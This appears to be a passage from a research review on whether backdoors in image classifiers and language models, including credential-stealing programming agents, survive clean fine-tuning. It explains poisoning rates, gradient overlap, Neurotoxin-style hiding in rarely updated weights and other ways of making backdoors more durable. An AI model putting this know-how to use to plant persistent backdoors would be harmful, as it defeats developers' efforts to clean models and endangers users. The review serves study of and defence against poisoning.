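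One circuit study, *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), did train its models further. It planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and used an optimizer to search for a small set of neurons to remove. In Llama, removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced the success rate of a refusal backdoor from 100% to zero, or to 0.4% on a different set of questions. Accuracy on a math test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. Because the search penalized overlap between the backdoor circuit and the rest of the network, the result shows that removing a nearly separate set of neurons is enough to disable the backdoor. It doesn't show that training naturally kept the two apart.

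Separation did not protect this backdoor from clean fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reduced its success rate to zero in both models, as did training only the neurons in the backdoor circuit. The fine-tuning ran for 16 epochs, twice as many as were used to plant the backdoor. *SafeSeek* describes the data as clean but does not specify whether it excluded triggered prompts with normal answers. If those prompts were excluded, the result is direct evidence that a backdoor can have a small, removable circuit and still not survive clean training; otherwise, the models learned to ignore the trigger from examples that contained it.

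## Does overlap with clean data predict forgetting?

The Llama backdoor in *SafeSeek* had a small circuit nearly separate from the rest of the network, but ordinary fine-tuning still removed it. Finding out whether that case is typical requires comparing many backdoors to see whether those that overlap least with clean data survive longest. Researchers who have done this disagree, partly because they measure overlap differently.

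### Three measures of overlap

The most direct measure of overlap compares features, the activations φ(x) that enter a classifier's last layer when it is given picture x. A triggered picture overlaps with clean data if its features are close to those of ordinary pictures.

The gradient angle compares the directions in which the two losses rise:

angle = arccos( g_clean · g_bd / (‖g_clean‖ ‖g_bd‖) ).

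The gradient overlap is positive below 90 degrees and negative above.

Task similarity compares the clean and backdoor tasks using only their data, not the network. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it using functions h that take an input and its label and return a number between 0 and 1. Each h has an average value on each task's data. The distance between the tasks is the largest difference between these two averages for any h, and similarity is one minus this distance. If triggered inputs never occur in ordinary data and the attacker can add the trigger to any input, the h that gives the largest difference returns 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for all others. The distance then equals the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that carried the trigger. A poisoning rate of 1% gives a similarity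 of 0.99, and 20% gives 0.80.

In tests with four datasets and six detection methods, Tang and colleagues found that backdoors with higher similarity are harder to detect. They did not test whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning. In the simple case above, their measure could predict survival only as well as the poisoning rate does.

### Backdoors learned from few examples

The poisoning rate seems to matter. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, using CIFAR-10 and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% (*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*). They then trained the networks on a set of clean pictures equal to 2% of the training set, updating either the whole network or only its last layer.

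Both methods worked at rates of 10% and above, where retraining only the last layer brought every attack below 5%. At lower rates, both usually failed. The last two columns of the table show variants in which Min and colleagues first replaced the last layer with random weights.

| Attack success rate | Before | Last layer only | Whole network | Whole network, new last layer | Earlier layers only, new last layer frozen |
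|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% poisoned | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 79.3% | 7.4% |
| Blended, 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 8.5% |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% | 49.8% | 6.5% |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 65.0% |
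| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 22.2% |
| Average | 89.9% | 90.9% | 74.4% | 52.6% | 15.1% |

(The label-consistent attack poisons pictures without changing their correct labels.) Min and colleagues call this a complete failure of fine-tuning. That is too strong for SSBA, but the contrast with high poisoning rates is large. They found the same pattern in two other networks and on a dataset of German traffic signs.

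To explain this, Min and colleagues plotted the last-layer features of two networks with the Blended backdoor, using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbors together as far as possible. With 10% poisoning, the images containing the trigger formed their own cluster, but with 1%, they lay among clean images from the attacker's target class. They conclude that entanglement with clean features protects a backdoor from fine-tuning.

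The dormant-neuron account in *Fine-Pruning* predicts the reverse: the well-separated backdoors should have lasted, and clean training should have weakened the entangled ones.

The evidence for entanglement is much weaker than the evidence on poisoning rates. It consists of t-SNE maps, which can distort the distances between clusters. Nobody computed a feature distance for each network and compared it with survival. The poisoning-rate threshold is not universal, though. Zhu and colleagues used a benchmark whose default poisoning rate is 10%, and their Blended backdoor still worked 82% of the time after fine-tuning. The BadNets results in *TARE* do fit the pattern, because the setup with the lower poisoning rate produced the more durable backdoors, but the setups also differed in architecture.

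A low poisoning rate doesn't force a backdoor to share features with clean data. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. If τ is the largest cosine between that example and any clean input, R bounds the length of the clean inputs, n is their number and C sets the strength of regularization, the poisoned example needs a length r of more than

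½ ( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) ).

When the example is exactly perpendicular to the clean data, τ is zero and the requirement falls to 1/√C, regardless of the dataset's size. That backdoor has the lowest possible poisoning rate and no overlap with the clean data.

### Forcing the features to move

Min and colleagues' remedy gives their account some causal support. In the last column of the table, the new last layer was random and frozen, so the network could regain its clean accuracy only by changing its features. In the column before it, the last layer was trained too, so it could adapt to the old features instead. Both versions began with the same large error on clean data, but the backdoors survived far better when the features didn't have to change (53% on average, against 15%). A lack of error to correct therefore can't be the whole explanation for their survival.

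Freezing a random layer cost about three points of clean accuracy, and on traffic signs it still left an average attack success rate of 44%. The final method, Feature Shift Tuning, therefore lets the last layer learn but adds a penalty to the loss,

α ⟨w, w_old⟩,

where w and w_old are the new and original weights of that layer. The penalty pushes w away from w_old, while a constraint keeps its length fixed. The average attack success rate fell from 88% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 82% to 0.4% on traffic signs, at a cost of about one point of clean accuracy.

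These results show that changing the features removes backdoors, but not that entanglement was why the backdoors had survived. The same remedy also removes backdoors planted at high poisoning rates, where the backdoor and clean features are separate, so it may work simply by moving the weights further. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning stays in a region of low backdoor loss even with all the available clean data, and proposes moving the weights further from their starting values to leave that region.

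In one comparison, deliberately making triggered and clean features overlap also gave a backdoor little extra protection from fine-tuning, if any. Min and colleagues tested Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to create this overlap, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Fine-tuning with a new, trainable last layer reduced its success rate from 83% to 49%. The same fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the ordinary Blended attack, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, from 92% to 50%.

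### Which clean examples does the trigger resemble?

Separation and entanglement can both preserve a backdoor, depending on which clean examples the triggered input resembles. Suppose a classifier has one score, w · φ(x), which is positive for the attacker's target class, and only w is trainable. Take one clean picture from the target class, with a score of 0.8 and a target of 1, and one from the triggered picture's true class, with a score of −0.8 and a target of −1. Their errors are −0.2 and +0.2. By the kernel formula, one step with learning rate η changes the triggered score by

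0.2η ( φ_trig · φ_target − φ_trig · φ_true ).

| Triggered features resemble | φ_trig · φ_target | φ_trig · φ_true | Change in triggered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target class | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.16η |
| The true class | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.16η |

The dormant-neuron account describes the first row. Min and colleagues' map of the 1% network looks like the middle row, where clean training maintains the backdoor. In the extreme case, a triggered picture has exactly the same features as a clean picture of the target class. Any last layer that labels the clean picture correctly must then give the triggered one the attacker's label. This explains why retraining the last layer achieved nothing at low poisoning rates.

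The same retraining's success at high rates is harder to explain. Those backdoors formed separate clusters, and they should have survived too if separate clusters meant zero overlap. But clusters can be separate without being perpendicular. For example, features of (3, 1) and (1, 3) are easy to tell apart, yet their inner product is 6, so training on one also changes the score of the other. The features in a ResNet-18 are never negative, so most pictures overlap to some extent. The separated backdoors may therefore belong in the last row, closer to the true class than to the target class. Min and colleagues did not report these inner products, so this explanation is untested.

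The poisoning rate also affects the backdoor's initial success rate. For SSBA, halving the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced initial success from 80% to 50%, which left less room for it to fall during fine-tuning. The poisoning rate may also affect the size of the backdoor's margin and how well the network fits the clean data before fine-tuning begins.

### Angles between gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured gradients directly in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They start from a theorem that a backdoor survives unchanged if the network's output is linear in its weights and clean training moves those weights perpendicular to the gradient of the triggered output. The theorem follows directly from the linear approximation, so its relevance depends on whether real backdoors meet these conditions.

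To check that clean training preserves a backdoor, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on data poisoned with BadNets for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. This is better evidence of survival than the similar experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which kept some poisoned images in the second stage. The network also still had many errors to correct on the clean task when the second stage began, so a lack of such errors doesn't explain why the backdoor survived.

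The angle in that experiment was only 71 to 73 degrees, which Zhang and colleagues treat as roughly perpendicular. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so the clean gradient had a component in a direction that strengthens the backdoor, with nearly a third of the gradient's full length. This positive overlap could explain the backdoor's survival just as well as orthogonality does.

They then computed the angle for 13 attacks and compared it with how well several defenses worked. They expected nearly perpendicular backdoors to be the easiest to remove, because a defender can change one behavior without disturbing the other. The defenses included fine-pruning and NAD, which trains the network to match the attention patterns of a teacher network. The table shows how many attacks still worked more than half the time after fine-pruning. The counts for NAD were the same.

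| Angle on CIFAR-10 | Attacks | Survivors on CIFAR-10 | Survivors on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65° | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 65° to 72° | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 72° | 6 | 2 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10, the angle only weakly predicts which attacks survive fine-pruning. The two attacks with the smallest angles survived, but so did SIG and LIRA, despite angles of about 72 and 73 degrees. When each surviving attack is paired with each removed one, the survivor has the smaller angle in 25 of 36 pairs, where chance would give 18. The same CIFAR-10 angles predict survival better on traffic signs, where the survivor has the smaller angle in 37 of 40 pairs. This suggests that the angle might predict survival beyond the data it was measured on, but Zhang and colleagues did not set this up as a test, and there were only 13 attacks. Fine-pruning also removes neurons, so the result may not carry over to plain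 fine-tuning.

All 13 angles were below 90 degrees, so the first-order formula predicts that a clean step would strengthen every one of these backdoors, especially those with small angles. This fits the survival of the small-angle attacks and the middle row of the earlier example, but not the negative overlap that Zhan and colleagues measured in unmodified programming agents. The usual sign of the overlap may therefore differ between kinds of model.

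Evidence from modified attacks is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues trained a patch backdoor to be less confident, the angle fell from 79 to 66 degrees and the success rate after fine-pruning rose from 4% to 14%. But when they restricted the backdoor to one class of picture, nine versions had similar angles, between 47 and 53 degrees, while their success rates after fine-pruning ranged from 6% to 50%.

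They also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%. The angle changed by less than four degrees for each trigger, and the two defenses always reduced the attack success rate to below 6%. This seems to contradict Min and colleagues' finding that a Blended backdoor survived plain fine-tuning at a 1% poisoning rate. The choice of defense explains part of the difference, since pruning before fine-tuning made Zhu and colleagues' Blended backdoor much easier to remove. Still, if a low poisoning rate entangles features, the gradient angle does not reflect it.

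### The amount and content of the clean data

Overlap also depends on what the developer trains on. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) planted triggers in BERT, an early transformer that developers adapt to many tasks. Each trigger produced a fixed pattern of activations rather than a particular label, so the backdoor could carry over to any classification task. They measured the backdoor's strength by counting how many copies of the trigger it took to flip the model's answer.

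Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews, using between 1,000 and 512,000 of them. Most triggers kept their strength up to about 128,000 reviews, when some weakened severely, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeating a small dataset weakened the triggers much less. Over 25 epochs, most weakened at first and then leveled off. With the usual 8,000 reviews, 25 epochs is 200,000 examples, more than a single pass through 128,000 different ones. The researchers argue that repeated data adds no information once the model has converged, whereas new data keeps changing it. In the kernel formula, new reviews keep supplying errors and also add gradients in new directions.

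A trigger word's frequency in the clean data didn't predict how well it survived. "The" appeared about 40,000 times, and fewer than two copies on average still flipped the answer, though a few copies in an ordinary review did not set off the backdoor. Words that mattered to the task survived less well. "Bad" needed about 15 copies and "great" about 8, compared with 2 to 4 for neutral words. This suggests that fine-tuning weakens a trigger when the task changes how the model processes that word, which word frequency doesn't measure. However, "disappointed" needed fewer than three copies. Each trigger also had its own activation pattern, which mattered more than the choice of word in a separate test, so the differences may not come from the words alone.

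Absence from the clean data can even cause forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. To score token v, a model takes the dot product of the token's output embedding u_v and the final activation h. If v is not the correct next token, the gradient with respect to u_v is π_v h, where π_v is the probability the model gave v. This gradient is small but never zero, and it always lowers v's score in that context. Adam can turn such small, consistent gradients into larger updates, as in the two-unit network.

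Adjusting the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting across seven configurations. Han and colleagues did not test backdoors, but a backdoor that makes a model write words missing from the clean data, such as French words, could fade in this way even if its trigger shares nothing with that data.

### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

A useful measure should predict survival in cases that weren't used to develop it. In the most careful attempt at this, *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked 64 ordinary facts in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters while LoRA fine-tuning taught the models new facts. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and the model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero.

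Their first-order approximation predicted how small weight changes would alter these margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered forecasts of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the approximation.

They then tried to identify only the facts safe from forgetting. Let a be the distance from a fact's margin to the danger line, and let R be an upper bound on how much the margin's sensitivity to weight changes shifts during the run. Their bound certifies a fact only if R is smaller than a and the estimated chance of forgetting is below 5%. It held in all 112 conditions, including 43 run as confirmation. No certified fact was forgotten in 34,256 checks.

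This method does predict out of sample, but its bound certified only 24% of the facts, and most of the others survived too. The measurements took as much compute as 38 fine-tuning runs of 40 steps each. The method also requires plain gradient descent, because under Adam the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps. An attacker could apply it to a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor's margin.

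*TuneAhead* (2026) proposes a forecast that takes less compute, made by fine-tuning briefly and measuring the drop in performance on an unrelated task. It reports that early forgetting predicts later over-specialization surprisingly well. For a backdoor, a short trial should track the log-probability of the backdoor response, because the success rate can stay high while the backdoor weakens.

Zhan and colleagues measured how backdoor survival varied with normalized gradient overlap and with the backdoor's initial strength, defined as the negative logarithm of its loss. Among variants of one model with overlap near zero, the weakest backdoor still succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with overlap, though not at every step.

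Backdoor strength and gradient overlap do not rank different models correctly. Among the versions that Zhan and colleagues deliberately made more durable, the 30-billion-parameter model had a stronger backdoor and a more positive overlap than the 7-billion-parameter model, but it kept a success rate of 37%, compared with 74% for the smaller model. None of these backdoor studies fitted a rule to one set of backdoors and tested it on another, as Su and Zhang did with facts. For now, the two measures can help to compare versions of the same model, but they can't be used to predict how much of a new backdoor will remain.

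## Experiments that change gradient overlap and watch survival

Most of the comparisons so far used backdoors without altering their gradient overlap. Two attacks with different gradient angles usually differ in other ways too, such as trigger type, the backdoor's margin and how well the network fits its clean data. Any of these could explain why one outlasts the other. Changing the gradient overlap of a single backdoor and repeating the same fine-tuning can rule out most of these alternatives, provided that the change affects nothing else that influences survival.

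Raising a negative gradient overlap to zero stops clean training from opposing the backdoor, and raising it above zero makes clean training reinforce it. Both changes should help the backdoor survive, so an experiment that moves the overlap from negative to positive can't distinguish whether backdoors last because clean training doesn't affect them or because it reinforces them. Separating these explanations requires cases with an overlap close to zero.

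### Conflicting gradients

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) uses the first-order formula to explain why fine-tuning overwrites backdoors in text classifiers. The researchers planted some backdoors in BERT with ordinary training and others with training that discouraged negative overlap, then fine-tuned all the models on clean data. In the clearest case, they planted the backdoor using one collection of film reviews and fine-tuned on another. Afterwards, the trigger made the ordinary model classify 14.5% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 99.8% for the adjusted model.

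The other results were less clear. In three more sentiment tests, the ordinary backdoor already survived at 100%, so the adjustment could not improve on it. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the adjustment raised survival in two of the four tests (from 39.5% to 50.5% and from 10.3% to 29.6%) and lowered it in the other two (from 25.5% to 14.3% and from 14.7% to 10.3%).

The adjustment also changed more than the overlap. In the 14.5% case, the ordinary model's clean accuracy after fine-tuning was only 83.1%, compared with 92.7% for the adjusted model. The ordinary method had probably damaged the model, which would have given fine-tuning more errors to correct and so larger updates. In a spam filter, the ordinary backdoor scored 97.1% and the adjusted one 0.4%, but the filter with the ordinary backdoor was probably letting nearly everything through, with or without the trigger.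 Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 41 out of 100, compared with 99 for a clean filter.

### Weights that clean training rarely changes

A second line of work comes from federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. An attacker who temporarily controls a few devices can plant a backdoor, and the honest devices then continue training on clean data. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) kept the attacker's changes out of the weights that honest updates changed most. They then counted the rounds of clean training before the backdoor's success rate fell below 50%. In a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, this took 67 rounds, compared with 11 for an ordinary backdoor. With a single common word as the trigger, it took 122 rounds instead of 32. Across text and image tasks, the backdoors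 usually lasted two to five times as long as ordinary ones.

The method relies on gradient sparsity, where a small share of the weights receives most of the gradient. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 1% of the gradient's components accounted for 99% of its norm in a pretrained model.

For example, suppose a model has 100 weights, one with a gradient of 10 and the other 99 with gradients of 0.1. The squared length of the gradient is 100 + 0.99, so the first weight accounts for 99% of it. A step of plain gradient descent moves that weight a hundred times as far as any other. If an attacker changes only the other 99 weights, the cosine between that change and the clean gradient can't be larger than

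√0.99 / √100.99 ≈ 0.1

in either direction. Clean training therefore undoes the change slowly. But the triggered output still depends on the first weight, so clean training can suppress the backdoor by moving that weight, as in the two-unit network. The small gradients also aren't zero, and Adam can enlarge their effect. This may be why the Neurotoxin backdoors lasted longer but still faded.

A flatter loss might also explain the longer survival. Zhang, Panda and colleagues found that the backdoor loss was flatter around Neurotoxin backdoors, so a small change to the weights in a typical direction should raise it less. But one of their tests counts against flatness as the main reason. When the server added a little random noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, while the Neurotoxin backdoor's fell from 70 to 41. A flatter backdoor should have resisted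 the noise better, whereas a backdoor in rarely updated weights should lose some of its advantage because the noise reaches those weights too. The evidence is limited, since the noise test used one trigger and the flatness measurements came from other tasks.

Later federated-learning results conflict on whether a backdoor lasts longer when it is separate from the clean task or integrated with it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that a backdoor decoupled from the main task lasted longer than Neurotoxin's. *SPA* (2025) tied the backdoor to the features of the attacker's target class, and its success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended. Both methods changed several things at once, so neither result isolates the effect of overlap. *STAIN-FL* (2026) varied the share of weights that the attacker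 avoided and found that persistence depended on thresholds, so the effect of avoiding weights may not be gradual.

### Strength and overlap in programming agents

Zhan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate overlap from other influences, using their credential-stealing programming agents. The unmodified backdoors began with a 100% success rate and had negative overlap in all three models. The first-order formula therefore correctly predicted that clean training would weaken them.

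They then adjusted each backdoored model before the clean fine-tuning, to make the backdoor stronger and its overlap less negative. When the backdoor response is almost certain, each extra point on their strength scale makes any other response about 2.7 times less likely. The table gives the normalized overlap.

| Model | Strength | Overlap | Attack success rate after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
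|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, unmodified | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 3B, adjusted | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
| 7B, unmodified | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 7B, adjusted | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30B, unmodified | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 30B, adjusted | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

The adjusted backdoors survived better in all three models, but their strength and overlap had both changed, so the improvement may not be due to overlap alone. The new overlaps were barely above zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, overlap rose by 0.095, but 0.079 of that rise only removed the conflict with clean training. Zhan and colleagues measured these overlaps on the attacker's own clean data, so an overlap of +0.001 could easily be negative on the developer's data.

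The comparison of model variants in the previous section was meant to separate the effects of overlap and strength. The researchers measured overlap on the clean data they later used for fine-tuning, and fine-tuned each variant at least twice. The variants whose success rates ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on strength, all had an overlap within 0.01 of zero. Survival generally rose with overlap in two groups of variants, one with a strength of about 13 and the other about 14.6.

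When Zhan and colleagues replaced the learned change with random low-rank changes to the weights, overlap stayed at about 0.011. The differences in the main experiment were therefore not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

A strong backdoor with almost no gradient overlap can thus survive 3,000 steps of fine-tuning nearly intact, even if fine-tuning doesn't noticeably reinforce it at the start. But a lack of initial conflict does not guarantee survival, since the weakest variants lost most of their success rate. Their overlap may have become negative as the weights moved, or second-order effects may have accumulated.

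A separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model also shows that favorable overlap isn't enough to preserve a weak backdoor. Without the part of the adjustment that increased strength, the overlap was still slightly positive (+0.006), but strength fell to 5.5. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded only 5% of the time, less often than with the unmodified backdoor, whose overlap was negative. A second version, without the part that raised the overlap, misbehaved on 99% of clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data trained directly against the behavior and removed it within one pass. This version can't show how overlap affects survival, because its bad behavior was no longer conditional.

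Strength and overlap depend on the same weights, so in the main comparison Zhan and colleagues could hold one only approximately constant while varying the other. They consider the separate causal effects of the two factors, and any interaction between them, not fully resolved.

The comparison also used an earlier division of the data, in which some examples appeared in more than one part. With that division, the unmodified backdoors kept success rates of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion one, compared with 20% and 8% after the data was separated by task. The range from 23% to 95% might therefore have been lower with fully separate data, even if the pattern held.

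### When training stops pushing

The unmodified backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept a success rate of 20% despite its negative overlap. To see whether more training would remove the rest, Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning on the same data for 3,100 steps. The rate fell only to 17%, and to 16% after another 800 steps. But when they switched to 4,871 clean examples that the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% over 3,100 steps.

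The new examples may have worked because they gave the model errors to correct. This would match Shen and colleagues' finding that new reviews weaken a backdoor more than repeated ones do. However, the comparison is confounded because the run on new data was longer and used failed attempts at programming tasks, while the original examples were successful attempts. Still, the old data had nearly stopped weakening the backdoor but had not strengthened it, so it seems more likely that the backdoor survived because the old data put little pressure on it than because the data reinforced it.

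Some agent backdoors survive much better without any adjustment. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor that leaked user data kept a success rate above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean tool-use examples. In a web-browsing test, the success rate stayed at 100%. The clean data in that test was the model's earlier training data without the poisoned examples, so fine-tuning probably had few errors left to correct. The high poisoning rates, 25% for web browsing and 50% for tool use, may also have strengthened these backdoors.

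In Zhan and colleagues' main test, reinforcement learning changed the success rates by no more than two percentage points, whether or not they had adjusted the backdoor. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning generally leaves backdoors intact, because the reinforcement learning used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the supervised fine-tuning and ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000.

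The changes were larger when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the interaction. The success rate rose from 6% to 12% for the unmodified 30-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 42% for the adjusted 7-billion-parameter model, but with only 100 triggered inputs, both increases could be chance. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter model's increase from 51% to 70%, on the earlier data split, is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused these increases or whether they would recur.

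Other studies also differ on how reinforcement learning affects backdoors. The backdoor's success rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7% in *Malice in Agentland* and changed little in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), it rose from about 1% to 30% in one model.

### Gradient similarity in small language models

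Cui, Han and colleagues report larger effects in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted backdoors that made small language models refuse to answer when asked about the sentiment of a review, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. They varied the similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients by choosing different triggers. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, two triggers both started with an attack success rate of 100%. The rate fell to 70% for the trigger with a cosine similarity of 0.20 and stayed at 100% for the trigger with a similarity of 0.60.

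Changing the trigger can change other properties of the backdoor, including its strength. Cui and colleagues also tested a third kind of trigger, chosen to produce the refusal reliably without regard to gradient similarity, which provides a partial check. In three models, its success rate also began at 100%, but clean fine-tuning reduced it to 91%, 4% and 77%. The trigger chosen for similarity stayed at 100% in all three, so choosing a trigger for reliability is not enough to explain the result. But backdoors that start at 100% can still differ greatly in strength, as the programming agents showed. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the similarity method to their 7-billion-parameter agent, the success rate after fine-tuning rose only from 40% to 52%.

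The backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 weakened during clean training, even though the first-order formula seems to predict that a backdoor with positive similarity would strengthen.

One likely reason is that Cui and colleagues defined similarity using gradients at the final layer's embeddings (the activations leaving the last transformer layer), while the formula uses gradients with respect to the parameters. For a single weight matrix, the overlap is the product of two factors, one comparing the gradients at its output and the other comparing the activations at its input. The embedding measure resembles the first factor and omits the second.

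The two measures can even have opposite signs. Suppose the backdoor and clean gradients at the embeddings are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so the cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Now suppose the conversion to parameter gradients gives the second coordinate five times as much weight in the inner product. The gradient overlap is then

(2 × 2) + 5 × (1 × −1) = −1,

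and a clean step weakens the backdoor. The proof in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* avoids this possibility by treating the link between embeddings and parameters as the same for clean and triggered inputs and reducing it to a positive constant. Real networks need not satisfy that assumption. A similarity of 0.20 could therefore go with a negative parameter overlap, and 0.60 doesn't guarantee a positive one. The overlap may also have changed during fine-tuning.

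A second experiment tested data replay, a routine precaution against forgetting in which a developer mixes old clean data into new training. Cui and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose backdoor had survived fine-tuning on clean reviews and fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming. Without replay, the attack success rate fell to 67%. With 2,000 clean reviews mixed in, it was 100%, and accuracy on ordinary sentiment questions was 88% instead of 81%, so replay protected the backdoor as well as the model's earlier ability.

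Cui and colleagues explain this through gradient alignment, meaning that training on each clean review would also strengthen the backdoor. But the reviews might only have preserved features that both behaviors use, without making the backdoor stronger. Freezing part of the model during the new training also kept the success rate at 100%, with no old reviews at all, though it left the model much worse at programming, with 10% accuracy instead of 46%. Preventing certain changes to the model was therefore enough to save the backdoor. We can't tell from the success rate whether replay did more than that, because the rate can't rise above 100%.

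### Left alone or reinforced?

These experiments support the view that backdoors survive when clean training doesn't oppose them. The evidence that clean training reinforces them is weaker. The most informative result is that backdoors in programming agents succeeded up to 95% of the time with overlap close to zero, where the first-order formula predicts almost no reinforcement. Reinforcement might still contribute in other cases, because survival generally rose with overlap among backdoors of similar strength.

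A backdoor can survive even when clean training changes many of the parameters behind it, because the gradient overlap can still be zero. Neurotoxin is the best evidence for the narrower idea that a backdoor lasts longer in rarely updated weights, and the noise test makes that explanation more plausible. Using those weights seems to be one way to reduce conflict with clean training, but not the only one.

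A backdoor that got stronger during supervised fine-tuning on clean data would be direct evidence of reinforcement. An experimenter could start with a backdoor that works about half the time, confirm that its overlap is positive when measured in the parameters and on the developer's own data, and then track the log-probability of the backdoor response during clean training. The log-probability should rise if clean training reinforces the backdoor, at least until the overlap changes enough to reverse the effect, and stay about the same if clean training doesn't affect it. The closest result so far is the increase from 51% to 70% in the programming agent, but that happened during reinforcement learning, which the overlap analysis doesn't cover.

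## Loss basins and paths between solutions

Gradient overlap describes the direction in which a clean training step pushes a backdoor, but not how far such steps can move the weights. According to the loss-basin explanation, fine-tuning keeps the weights in the region where they started, and the solutions in that region share the backdoor. Testing this explanation requires a way to tell whether two sets of weights lie in the same region.

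### Barriers and paths

A loss surface gives the loss for every possible setting of a network's weights, much as a map gives the height of every place. The surface has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so researchers usually measure it along a line. The straight line between two trained networks θ_A and θ_B consists of the points

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ between 0 and 1.

If the two networks have about the same loss, the loss barrier between them, in the standard definition that *BUMP* (2026) uses, is

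max_λ L(θ(λ)) − ½( L(θ_A) + L(θ_B) ).

The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. When the two networks' losses differ, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) subtracts (1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B) instead, so that a linear change in loss from one network to the other doesn't count as a barrier.

A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, the network f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x), with a₁ = w₁ = 1 and a₂ = w₂ = −1, outputs x for every input. Swapping the two units gives a₁ = w₁ = −1 and a₂ = w₂ = 1, and the output is still x. But halfway along the straight line between these networks, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero too. If the target is x, the loss ½(f − x)² at x = 1 rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 along this line, so the barrier is ½.

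A curved path can avoid this barrier if the network has a third, spare unit. The spare unit replaces one of the others, which can then change sign without affecting the output, and a few such exchanges complete the swap. Without spare units, there may be no path that avoids the barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* proves that in narrow networks the zero-loss region can split into separate pieces and that different optimizers can end up in different pieces.

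In larger networks, curved paths of low loss usually exist even between separately trained solutions. Straight paths are rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they typically exist only if the two networks shared the early part of their training, or if one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's.

These findings weaken the basin explanation if a basin is any connected region of low loss. A backdoored network and a backdoor-free one may well be in the same basin under that definition, so staying in it can't explain why the backdoor survives. The explanation requires a narrower region, such as the set of weights connected to the starting point by a straight line along which loss stays low.

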